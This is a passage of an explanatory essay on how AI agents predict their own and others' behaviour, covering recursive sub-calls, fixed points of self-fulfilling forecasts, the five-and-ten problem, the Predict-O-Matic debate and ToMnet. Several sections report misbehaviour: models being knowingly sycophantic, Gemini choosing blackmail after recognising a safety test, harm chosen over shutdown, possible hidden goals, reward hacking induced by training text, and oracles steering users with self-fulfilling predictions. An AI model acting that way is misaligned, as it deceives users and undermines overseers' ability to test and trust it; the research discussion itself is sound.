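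Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they had an unbiased answer available and overrode it in the user's favour. A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose the caller leans towards the user by 1 logit, and a report adds 3 logits to whichever side it supports. The caller would follow a favourable report 98% of the time (3 + 1 = 4 logits) and an unfavourable one 88% of the time (3 − 1 = 2 logits). This could happen even if the caller didn't represent its leaning as a bias. The experiment does show that a correct report may not fully correct the caller, and that the remaining error can run in the same direction as the original.

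The database agent could treat forecasts about itself in the same way. If it leans towards accepting jobs, it may believe a forecast that it would investigate the failed records but explain away a forecast that it would skip them.

### Recursive language models

Most systems that call copies of themselves do so to divide up work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) used such calls to process texts too long for a model to read at once. Their harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session that stays open between steps. The main model at first receives only a few details about the text, such as its length and opening. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to a sub-model.

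In one benchmark, OOLONG, the system is given a long list of questions and has to answer something about their categories, such as whether one category is more common than another. The main system can write a loop that sends each question to the sub-model, stores the label it returns and counts the labels at the end. Each sub-call receives a piece of the text and an instruction, and returns a string. The main system may never read the individual answers, because its code handles them. It also sees only a shortened version of anything the code prints, so its context stays short.

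With GPT-5 as the main system and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls, the scores out of 100 were:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Python session, no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG, questions about pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

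The second column of scores is the control, and it shows that nearly all the gain on the first two tasks came from storing the text outside the model. The sub-calls mattered most on the two versions of OOLONG, where the system has to interpret almost every line and a keyword search isn't enough. The pairs version has only 20 questions, so its scores are less certain.

The average price per OOLONG task rose from $0.14 for GPT-5 alone to $0.43 with one level of sub-calls and $1.10 with two. The standard deviation with two levels was $3.25. Across the benchmarks, a typical run with sub-calls was cheaper than a typical run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. Runs were also slow, because the harness ran the calls one at a time.

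Another main system, Qwen3-Coder, did worse with deeper calls. It scored 48.0 on OOLONG with one level of calls, 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in its code, which sub-calls repeat when they can also write code. Qwen3-Coder also made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

The number of calls can grow quickly with depth. If each model makes ten calls to full-size copies, three levels below the main system would bring the total to 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 full-size runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a maximum depth. Models at the lowest level can't make calls, which stops the nesting in the same way as Minsky's empty innermost model.

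*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Without sub-calls, both models found a phrase hidden in a long text every time. DeepSeek's success rate fell to 85% with one level of sub-calls and 70% with two, while its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. On OOLONG, Kimi's score fell from 86.6 without sub-calls to 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level, but it scored 0 without sub-calls because it gave answers in the wrong format, so the true gain is unclear.

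Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 examples, so the difference between 85% and 70% is 17 successes against 14 and could be due to chance. The slowdown is much clearer. One failure resembles the faulty queries in Christian and Mazor's experiments. When asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, as if a copy had received the question without the text.

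Models can learn to make better calls. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 examples of a larger model making such calls, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. They trained it only as the caller, because answering a sub-call is much like answering any other request. Self-prediction may also require training only the caller, which has to learn when to call the copy and what to include, because the copy already behaves like itself.

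### Training models to start and join threads

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to call copies of itself. The model can write a *spawn* command with a list of texts, and the harness starts one copy, or *thread*, on each text. The threads run at the same time, and each ends with a *join* command containing the message it returns to the caller. The caller continues once all the threads have finished.

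One test of this method used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to reach a target. With 1, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 10, one solution is (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). A caller could try 8 − 6 = 2 and give a thread the remaining problem of making 10 from 2, 1 and 4. The thread needs no other history. It returns a solution if it finds one, and otherwise discards its working and returns no solution path.

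The model had only 228 million parameters. It learned the game from 500,000 examples worked by a conventional program, then trained on its own successes. With at most 4,096 tokens in any one thread, it solved 83.4% of puzzles, compared with 60.0% for a similar model that searched in a single thread. Part of this advantage comes from writing more tokens in total. When the two were compared at 20,000 total tokens, before the second stage of training, the multi-thread model solved 80.1%, and the single-thread model, which took a vote among several attempts, solved 66.6%. Below about 4,000 tokens, using multiple threads made the results worse because the model used some of its tokens to manage them.

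The second stage of training raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4% and the average number of threads from 6.1 to 8.2. To find out whether the model had learned to make better calls or just more of them, Pan and colleagues had it use the maximum of ten threads both before and after this training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.2% before and 83.3% after, so the training had mainly taught the model to call more often.

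*ThreadWeaver* passes more information in both directions. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained Qwen3-8B to write an outline of independent sub-tasks in the middle of a maths solution. Each thread receives all the text up to that point and works on one item. At the join, the harness adds the threads' full output to the main text. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 during training, plus a bonus for saving time:

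bonus = min(0.5 × (1 − *L*_longest / *L*_total), 0.2)

*L*_total is the number of tokens in the whole solution, and *L*_longest is the longest sequence that the model has to write in order. If a solution has 20,000 tokens and the longest sequence is 15,000, the bonus is 0.125. Wrong answers earn no bonus, so the model can't gain by splitting up a problem carelessly.

Accuracy on six sets of maths problems was 71.9% with threads, compared with 72.2% for a version without them. The longest sequence shrank from an average of 15,100 tokens to 13,200, and the average speed-up per problem was 1.22. In a test on 50 problems, using four processors instead of one cut the time from 162 to 142 seconds, a speed-up of 1.14. The saving was modest partly because many steps in a solution depend on earlier ones.

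A fresh-context copy is the right choice for predicting what the system would have said if it hadn't known something, because the caller can leave that information out. To predict what the system will do next if some event happens, it is better to use a thread that inherits the whole text, since the main system will still have its history when the event occurs. The database agent could start several such threads, each with a different imagined failure added at the end.

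### Sub-agents in 2026

Coding and research agents now often start *sub-agents*, which can use tools and take many steps before reporting back. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models manage groups of sub-agents. In the systems it covers, a main agent creates sub-agents while it works, gives each a role, tools and a context, and combines their reports. The main agent can also run them on different models, so a sub-agent may not be a copy of the agent that started it.

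Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to manage sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. During training, Moonshot gave the model extra rewards for working in parallel and for finishing, then reduced them over time. It also measured whether the parallel work made real progress, since a model rewarded for working in parallel could otherwise start sub-agents that achieve nothing. Moonshot has not published the full method, so outsiders can't easily check these figures.

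In an experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed sub-agents that ran on another company's model, MiniMax-M2.5. The manager only chose which earlier solution each sub-agent should try to improve, and couldn't write queries. MiniMax-M2.5 could do the sub-agents' work but struggled as the manager, even with only this one decision to make.

Mixing models makes sense for dividing work, where only the quality of the answer matters, but it is a problem for self-prediction. If GPT-5 calls GPT-5-mini to decide what to do about the failed records, the response is evidence about how GPT-5-mini behaves. A developer could use GPT-5-mini as a reduced copy of GPT-5, but would first have to measure how closely its behaviour matches GPT-5's.

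### When a copy's answer is good evidence

A copy of the database agent predicts the agent's behaviour better the more closely it matches the agent's parameters, settings and relevant information. The agent also has to run the copy enough times to estimate a probability.

The copy's settings can change its prediction even when the model and the query are right. Suppose the agent's true probabilities are 60% for investigating, 30% for skipping and 10% for stopping, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 0, the copy always picks the most probable action, so a hundred runs would all return "investigate". The copy's system instructions, available tools and the amount of reasoning allowed should also match the agent's. The tool in Christian and Mazor's experiments accepted only a prompt, so the caller could not set any of these.

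Identical settings may not give identical results. Christian and Mazor ran GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed, and its probabilities still varied substantially from call to call. They attribute this to how the provider spreads the computation over many machines, and they averaged 50 calls to get stable values.

How many runs the agent needs depends on the decision. With the earlier payoffs, the job is worth 10 if the agent investigates, −30 if it skips the records and −5 if it stops. If the chance of stopping is 10% and the chance of skipping is *s*, the job's value is

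10(0.9 − *s*) − 30*s* − 0.5 = 8.5 − 40*s*

The agent should therefore decline when *s* is above 21.25%. Its true value is 30%, so accepting would be a mistake. If the agent accepts whenever the share of skips among its copies is below 21.25%, these are the chances of getting it wrong:

| Runs | Accepts if it sees | Chance of wrongly accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 or 1 skips | 53% |
| 20 | 4 skips or fewer | 24% |
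| 100 | 21 skips or fewer | 3% |

A hundred runs would take a great deal of compute if each one simulated the whole job. They take less if the query describes the moment when the records fail and each copy makes only that one decision.

More runs can't make up for a bad query. If the caller forgets to mention that the old database is locked, the copies might skip the records only 10% of the time. A hundred runs would then give a stable estimate close to 10%, and the agent would almost certainly accept. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an estimate from *n* runs is

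√(*d*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the copies' true rate and *d* is its distance from the main system's rate. For the faulty query, *d* is 20 percentage points and the typical error with 100 runs is about 20.2 points. For a correct query, *d* is zero, and 20 runs give a typical error of about 10.2 points.

The agent can't determine *d* from the reports, because copies that share a faulty query will agree. A developer could measure it on past jobs by picking moments when the agent made an important decision, having the agent write a query about each one, and running many copies on each query. The developer would then run the same model many times from the full history up to each moment. Both sets of runs use the same parameters and settings, so any difference beyond sampling error must come from what the query left out or changed.

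## When a prediction changes the behaviour it predicts

Suppose the database agent reads a yes-or-no forecast of its own behaviour and then does the opposite. It skips the failed records if its self-model predicts that it will investigate them, and investigates them if the self-model predicts that it won't, so either forecast is wrong. The contrary decider in Lloyd's proof also reversed a forecast, but Lloyd's conclusion was about how long forecasting takes. Here the self-model fails even with unlimited time and a perfect copy of the agent, because the agent decides only after reading the forecast.

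*Embedded Agency* compares this to mapping the route of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and then build something else. The map can be correct only if the builders don't see it. Similarly, a developer could get a correct forecast of a contrary agent by reading the report without showing it to the agent.

Few developers would want an agent that always does the opposite of what is predicted, but milder reactions are plausible. An agent might take more care after a warning, or less after praise. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reviews research showing that merely asking people whether they will do something often makes them more likely to do it. An agent's query to its smaller copy stays in its context, so writing the query might also change its behaviour, whatever prediction comes back.

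### Forecasts that remain true

Let *p* be the probability that the report gives for an action, and let *f*(*p*) be the probability that the agent takes the action after reading the report. The report is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Such a value of *p* is called a *fixed point* of *f*.

If *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the report never causes a jump in behaviour, it has at least one fixed point. Since *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, the graph of *f* starts on or above the diagonal line *f*(*p*) = *p* and ends on or below it. Because the graph is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several actions at once. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used the theorem to argue that a social scientist can publish a correct prediction even though people react to it. Herbert Simon made the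 same argument that year about election polls.

For example, let *p* be the probability that the database agent investigates, and suppose that praise makes it careless:

*f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*

After a report of *p*, the agent investigates with probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which is 90% of the time after a report of 0% and 30% of the time after a report of 100%. Without a report, it investigates 60% of the time, as before. If the self-model reports this 60%, the agent investigates only 54% of the time. The only correct report is 56.25%, the solution to *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*.

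The self-model could find this number by trial and error. Reporting 60% produces an actual rate of 54%, reporting 54% produces 57.6%, and reporting 57.6% produces about 55.4%. Each error is 0.6 times the one before, in the opposite direction. If a one-point change in the report shifted the agent's behaviour by more than one point, the errors would grow. In that case, the self-model could instead keep halving the range in which the fixed point must lie, and ten halvings would narrow it to a tenth of a percentage point. With either method, each trial requires running a copy many times with that report in its text.

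Now suppose the agent tends to do what its reports predict. It investigates 10% of the time if *p* is below one half and 90% of the time otherwise. This response has two fixed points, 0.1 and 0.9, and a report of either value is still correct after the agent reads it. If the response rose steeply instead of jumping, there would be a third fixed point near one half, but a report slightly off that point would move the behaviour much further from it.

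Suppose a contrary agent investigates 90% of the time if *p*, the reported probability that it will investigate, is below one half, and 10% of the time otherwise. There is no fixed point, and every report is wrong by at least 40 percentage points. A correct report can exist if the agent can't read the report precisely. For example, suppose its reading is off by up to 10 points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The probability that it investigates then falls steadily from 90% at a report of 40% to 10% at a report of 60%, and a report of 50% is correct. Reflective oracles avoid contradictions in a similar way, by answering some questions at random.

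### Which forecast to return

The correct report depends on whether the main system will still have the report in its context when it makes the predicted decision. If the agent uses the report only to decide whether to accept the job, and the harness then deletes it, the agent will have no forecast in its context when it reaches the failed records, so the self-model should return 60%. If the report stays in the agent's context, the self-model should return 56.25%. To predict this second case, the self-model needs the report in its own context too.

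When there are two fixed points, both predictions would come true, so accuracy can't settle which one to return. With the earlier payoffs and a 10% chance of stopping, the job is worth 8.5 if the agent investigates 90% of the time and −23.5 if it investigates 10% of the time. Whichever prediction the self-model returns in effect determines what the agent will do. *Embedded Agency* points out that a predictor can control an agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true, but how the agent responds to predictions determines which ones those are. An agent that behaves the same way whatever it reads can't be steered like this, but it also can't improve after a warning. It can still use a forecast to turn down the job.

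A self-model that learns from its accuracy may not return a fixed point even where one exists. Suppose its penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent investigates and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*))

The first part measures how wrong the report is. The second measures how unpredictable the agent is, and it is largest when the agent is equally likely to investigate or not. For *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, the total is 2.2*p*² − 2.4*p* + 0.9, which is smallest when *p* is about 0.545. The agent then investigates 57.3% of the time. The self-model scores best by giving a report that is wrong by almost three percentage points, because this makes the agent slightly more predictable.

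The training method can remove this incentive by treating *f*(*p*) as a constant whenever it adjusts the report. The adjustment is then proportional to *p* − *f*(*p*), so it stops only at a fixed point. The titles of two posts from 2022 and 2023 state these results in general form: *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* and *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Both are in the list *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

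### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also run into trouble when it predicts its own choice while still making it. *Embedded Agency* shows this with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent has its own source code and the code of its simple world, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 would pay more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. If a long search finds none, it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though the $10 obviously pays more.

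In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it counts as true whenever A is false. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is therefore true of any agent that takes the $5 instead.

The other ingredient is Löb's theorem. If a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

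1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent eventually finds it. According to P, the $5 pays more, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The agent can prove this much from the source code.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P.
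7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and the agent can't avoid this result by thinking for longer. The statement about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes the $10, and that statement is why the agent doesn't take it. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof.

A related problem arises when an agent assigns probabilities to its own actions. The usual way to calculate the expected reward from an action is to consider only the cases where the agent takes it, which involves dividing by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it won't take the action, this means dividing by zero. A database agent that is certain it will decline the job can't use this method to find out what would happen if it accepted.

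*Embedded Agency* uses the problem to show that the theory of choice is missing something, not to predict that real machines will fail in this way. People have no trouble taking the $10 even when they know in advance that they will, so the theory should be able to explain how. If they try to imagine taking the $5, they may come up with something absurd, such as having gone blind, but this does no harm because they are imagining the worse option.

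### Proposed repairs and their costs

One proposal is for the agent to search for short proofs first and act on the first pair of results about the two options. The agent then takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that taking each bill pays its face value. But spurious proofs can also be short. Replacing the world's program with a much more complicated equivalent makes the intended proof longer but hardly lengthens the spurious one, which doesn't need to work through the program.

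Another approach is to have the agent allow for some doubt about what it will do, for instance because its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible answers. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose left is worth 5 and right is worth 10, but the damage costs 100. Because the agent goes right only when it is damaged, it values going right at −90 and keeps going left. Doubt about which problem it faces doesn't help either. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work for the case in which it does.

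The agent could instead take every action occasionally and learn from the results. This is called *epsilon-exploration*, and AIQI uses it. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about ordinary ones. *Embedded Agency* suggests another rule: if an agent is too sure of its next action, it should take a different one, so that any confident prediction of its own choice is wrong.

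Exploration requires many similar decisions, and it can mislead an agent if others predict its behaviour. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals at random while exploring, the theft might go unpunished as a one-off, which would suggest that stealing is worthwhile. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

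Planners avoid the five-and-ten problem by treating the next action as an input. In the imagination-augmented agent, the program fixed the first action of each rollout, so the agent received an estimate even for actions it would never choose. The database agent could start a copy from a text in which it has already accepted the job. This approach treats the choice as coming from outside the world, as if the agent were Alexei and not Emmy. That is harmless for most decisions, but it can mislead the agent when something in the world has already responded to a prediction of its choice.

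### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Even a system that only makes predictions might have to forecast itself if its predictions affect the world. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, explored this in a 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. Its characters argue about a machine that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. An intern says that several predictions could each come true if the machine announced them, so it would have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician replies that training only makes the machine's outputs more like past observations, and that its predictions might never settle on a self-fulfilling one and could cycle or wander instead. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can also profit by causing events that nobody else expects.

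Demski later wrote that he didn't fully endorse any of the characters. He pointed out that some theoretical methods search for fixed points and choose between them, but this takes a great deal of computation. Most learning methods don't guarantee a fixed point. Whether predictions stabilise also depends on the world. An announcement that ties are in fashion may keep people wearing them, while a fad can end because everyone has heard of it.

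John Maxwell answered that a pure predictor wouldn't treat itself as special, because learning algorithms look for patterns in data about themselves just as they do in any other data. The predictor's world model might include a machine called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it wouldn't identify that machine as the predictor itself. If its own next prediction affected what it was predicting, the predictor would either get stuck simulating itself simulating itself or fall back on a rough model of the machine. He called this kind of system a dualist predictor and offered $100 for the first clear account of how it could go wrong.

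Maxwell compared this problem to one faced by a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued. Before publishing an article saying so, the analyst realises that it will make the price fall, so the claim will no longer be true. The analyst can then look for a claim that will still be true after investors have read it. Maxwell argued that this check is an additional step. A program that reads its data once and outputs a prediction doesn't perform it unless somebody builds it in.

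Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. A network that had to predict itself would contain two descriptions of its prediction process, one in the machinery that makes predictions and one in its world model. Training favours simple networks, so he expected the two to merge, which would give the predictor something like a self. Maxwell thought this was like expecting a file-compression program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself".

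The self-prediction experiments by Binder and colleagues give Hubinger's view some support, because when GPT-4o's answers changed, its predictions of them changed too. But even if the model uses some of the same mechanisms for both, it may not know that its predictions affect the world.

Another commenter pointed out a more important difference, which is whether the predictor is trained on the outcomes of its own forecasts. If it learns only from a fixed set of past events, its predictions can't affect the data used to score it, so training gives self-fulfilling predictions no advantage. But if a developer let the predictor make live forecasts and then trained it on the outcomes, predictions that brought themselves about would score well, and training would favour whatever produced them. Maxwell replied that this was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards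 of its actions, than to the design he had in mind. The commenter agreed, but said a developer could end up with such a set-up while still thinking of it as ordinary prediction.

A reader also gave a small model in which the predictor has no idea that it affects anything. Each round ends in A or B. If the predictor announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that B has some fixed probability, estimates it from past rounds, and announces B with that probability. If it announces B a fraction *q* of the time, B happens in a fraction

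*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)

of rounds, which is more than *q* unless *q* is already 1. The predictor therefore raises its estimate until it always announces B. If a developer repeatedly refitted it to the latest results, the share of A announcements would halve about every 69 refits. Announcing A was almost as accurate, but a difference of one percentage point decided the outcome.

Demski described a similar case in which a person asks the machine what they will do and often follows the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next answers fit even better. Together they reach a fixed point without searching for one. The same thing happens when a self-model keeps learning from an agent that reads its reports. With the agent that lives up to its reports, if the self-model starts with a forecast of 60%, the agent will investigate 90% of the time and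 the self-model will raise its forecast to match. A starting forecast of 40% will instead fall to 10%.

A rough self-model can also be enough for a predictor to select self-fulfilling prophecies deliberately. One reader imagined a predictor whose world model contains the belief that the metal box on the desk, which is the predictor itself, always gives the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. Its world model includes the fact that the owner's efforts to preserve the records depend on the box's answer. It therefore predicts that the box will give the lowest probability that would prove correct once announced, since worried owners buy more paper. That probability is then the correct answer, so the predictor gives it. The predictor doesn't need to simulate itself in detail, because the belief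 that it follows this simple rule is enough to make it do so.

These replies seem to me to shift the question from whether a predictor has a concept of itself to whether its forecasts affect the events it learns from. Maxwell's November 2019 follow-up was titled *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes proposes preventing the problem by designing a system that learns to predict data from the internet but never represents any part of the world as itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that computer, without concluding that the project was itself. To find a treatment for cancer, users would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years, and then try the treatment described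 in it.

Byrnes argues that an AI oracle that doesn't know it has outputs can't plan to manipulate people with them. But after its first success, newspapers would report on it, so it would learn to predict "the oracle in Mexico" from the outside, and perhaps read its own code. If someone then asked it how to cure Alzheimer's disease, it might describe scientists who get the answer from that oracle. Its answer would then depend on a rough model of its own behaviour. Byrnes suggests asking instead for a scenario in which people with no access to AI oracles find the cure.

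Readers doubted that anyone could build such a system. One argued that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training on prediction could produce the concept Byrnes wanted to exclude. Byrnes then withdrew one of his examples. He had assumed that an ideal program searching for the best predictor of the internet would be unaware of itself, but the predictor it found might be aware of itself.

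Another reader suggested removing all traces of the system's influence from its data, but doubted that this was practical. He had helped remove personal details from customer records at an advertising company, and later found that the remaining data still narrowed each customer's identity to about three people. Byrnes preferred to keep information about the system's own processing out of its world model, which he saw as a hardware and software security problem.

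Even if that worked, it wouldn't stop the drift in the A-and-B example, where the predictor had no information about its own processing. Byrnes's design could rule out deliberate manipulation and still produce self-fulfilling predictions if the oracle kept learning from a world that its answers influenced. He also notes that the design doesn't suit agents, which would start to model themselves and adjust to the model. A developer can still use his way of asking questions with a self-model, by asking what the database agent would do if it had never read a forecast and then making sure the agent doesn't read one.

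### Self-models as causes of behaviour

The database agent might also act on an internal forecast that nobody asked for. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, argues that language models in general act this way. On this view, a model predicts which continuation best fits its picture of the situation, including its picture of itself, rather than choosing actions to achieve a separate goal. The surrounding program then turns the prediction into an action.

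The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it. For example, grabbing a glass of water is an action if believing "I grab that glass of water" reliably leads to grabbing it. A goal is something the system expects to happen and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. The sunrise isn't a goal, because it happens whatever the system does. The essay notes that this definition of a goal leaves out long-term goals that initially seem unlikely, such as winning an Olympic medal, and that it doesn't offer a full mathematical theory.

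In this account, an action is a kind of self-fulfilling prediction, like the two correct reports for the agent that lives up to its forecasts. Changing the model's picture of itself should therefore change what it does. The essay cites an experiment from the paper *The Artificial Self*, in which an AI assistant had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down before it could achieve its assigned goal. The researchers changed either the goal or the description of what kind of entity the assistant was. Changing the description affected its behaviour about as much as changing the goal.

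The essay's other main example comes from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. A second language model sorted the cases by what Gemini seemed to think was going on. Gemini tended to choose the unethical option when it saw the situation as a puzzle or a simulation, and to avoid it when it suspected a trap. In one case it recognised a safety test and chose blackmail, commenting, "This perfectly fits the scenario." The essay argues that the behaviour of a system with a stable goal would depend less on how it interpreted the scenario.

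Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that a self-model caused the behaviour. A description in the system prompt is also an instruction, and a model that had only learned to continue a cautious character's text cautiously would respond to it in the same way. The same clues might have led to both Gemini's interpretation and its choice. A system with a stable goal could also reasonably act differently in a puzzle, where no real person gets hurt.

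The essay also reports that GPT-5.2 prefers to be described as a mechanical tool, while Claude models prefer to be described as agents with coherent intentions. It suggests that some GPT models may have learned to play down their self-models, and that this could be an early sign of hidden goals. But these preferences are statements that models make about themselves, and such statements were poor evidence of behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, so they can't establish much about what causes it.

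Those tests also count against a simple version of the theory. If a model's general expectations about itself determined its behaviour, its forecasts should have matched its behaviour far better than they did. A defender could answer that the behaviour depends on a prediction the model makes in the moment, which it can't report when asked about a whole class of cases. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test. For single tokens, the claim that a language model acts by predicting its output is true by design, so it doesn't distinguish the theory from any other account.

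### Telling self-prediction from habit

A trained habit leads directly from a situation to an action. If the agent has learned to skip failing records when time is short, it can do so without predicting its own behaviour, and a prediction it gives when asked may have no effect on what it does. If the agent instead acts on its self-predictions, changing the prediction while keeping the situation the same should change the action.

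A developer could test this by telling the agent that past runs of the same system skipped the records 80% of the time, then measuring how often it skips them. A control condition would give the same figure for an unrelated system. Suppose the skipping rate rises from 30% to 45% in the first condition and to 43% in the control. Most of the increase would then come from the suggestion that skipping is normal, and only two percentage points could come from the agent's model of itself. Measuring such a small difference reliably would take about 5,000 runs per condition, enough to reduce its standard error to one percentage point.

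Training offers a stronger test, because the new self-description wouldn't have to appear in the prompt. The developer would train one version of the agent to answer questions about itself with "I usually skip failed records", and another to say the same about a different system. Neither version would be trained on examples of skipping. If only the first version began to skip more often, its self-model would be a likely cause. The second version is a control, because a model could learn to skip records by imitating what it reads, without applying the text to itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reports that training on text about a kind of cheating can be enough to make a model cheat.

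The most direct test would be to alter the prediction inside the network. Bush and colleagues changed the plans they found in their Sokoban agent, and its moves changed accordingly. For a language model, researchers would first have to find activity that predicts its answers about its own behaviour but not its answers about other systems. They could then alter that activity while the model was acting. If its behaviour shifted towards the altered prediction, and random changes of the same size had little effect, habit alone would be a poor explanation. If the model's answers about itself changed but its behaviour didn't, the self-model would be describing the system without controlling it.

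## Reduced models of other agents

The database agent may also have to predict other agents. Suppose another company's agent adds invoices to the billing records during the move. When the old database locks, the invoicing agent might wait, or it might save its invoices elsewhere and create conflicts that someone has to resolve later. The database agent can't run a copy of the invoicing agent, so it has to build a model from the behaviour it can observe.

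One way to model another agent is to train a separate network on records of many agents' behaviour, which takes a lot of data. An agent can instead reuse its own policy and work out which goal would have made it act as the other agent did. This takes very little data, but it assumes that the two agents would act alike if they had the same goal.

### A separate network trained on behaviour

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents that move around small grids. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to represent what others want, believe and intend.

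ToMnet has three parts. The *character net* takes records of an agent's past episodes, turns each into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to form a character summary. The *mental state net* takes this summary and what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and produces a second summary. The *prediction net* takes both summaries and the current layout of the grid, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next move, the object it will eventually take and the squares it will visit.

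The researchers trained all three parts together on many different agents. The parameters therefore represent what those agents have in common, while the summaries represent how each agent differs. This lets ToMnet predict a new agent's behaviour after only a few observations.

In the simplest experiment, each agent chose between five moves with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. In one population, most agents made the same move nearly every time. In another, the probabilities were much more even. If an observer has seen an agent move left once, the best forecast that it will move left again is

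(α + 1) / (5α + 1)

where α is 0.01 for the predictable population and 3 for the more random one. These values give 96% and 25%. ToMnet learned to make forecasts close to the best possible ones for the population it trained on, but it did worse on agents from other populations. An observer that had seen only predictable agents would be far too confident about a random one. When the training included both populations, ToMnet learned to infer which kind of agent it was watching.

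Other agents each preferred one of four objects. A fifth of these agents incurred a large penalty for every step, so they usually took the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again. Its prediction was less certain when the agent had taken the closest object, since the agent might only have been avoiding extra steps.

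Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet on 120 neural-network agents that were not in its training data. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred which kind each agent was from its past behaviour. When the researchers limited how much information the character summary could hold, the summaries also showed that some of the agents without memory followed walls clockwise and others anticlockwise, which they hadn't known.

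The best-known ToMnet experiment copies the Sally-Anne test, in which a child sees someone move an object while its owner is away, and has to say where the owner thinks it is. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object but had to walk to another target before coming back for it. When the agent reached the target, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it went back to the object's old location. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, yet it predicted this mistake, even when its training had included no swaps. However, it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents, because it hadn't learned a sharp limit to what they could see.

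A later version also predicted the agents' beliefs about where things were, but the researchers had to train it on belief reports from the agents themselves, which outsiders usually can't get. These reports had no influence on what the agents did so, as with self-models, a model that correctly predicts an agent's reports might still be wrong about its behaviour.

### Reusing one's own policy

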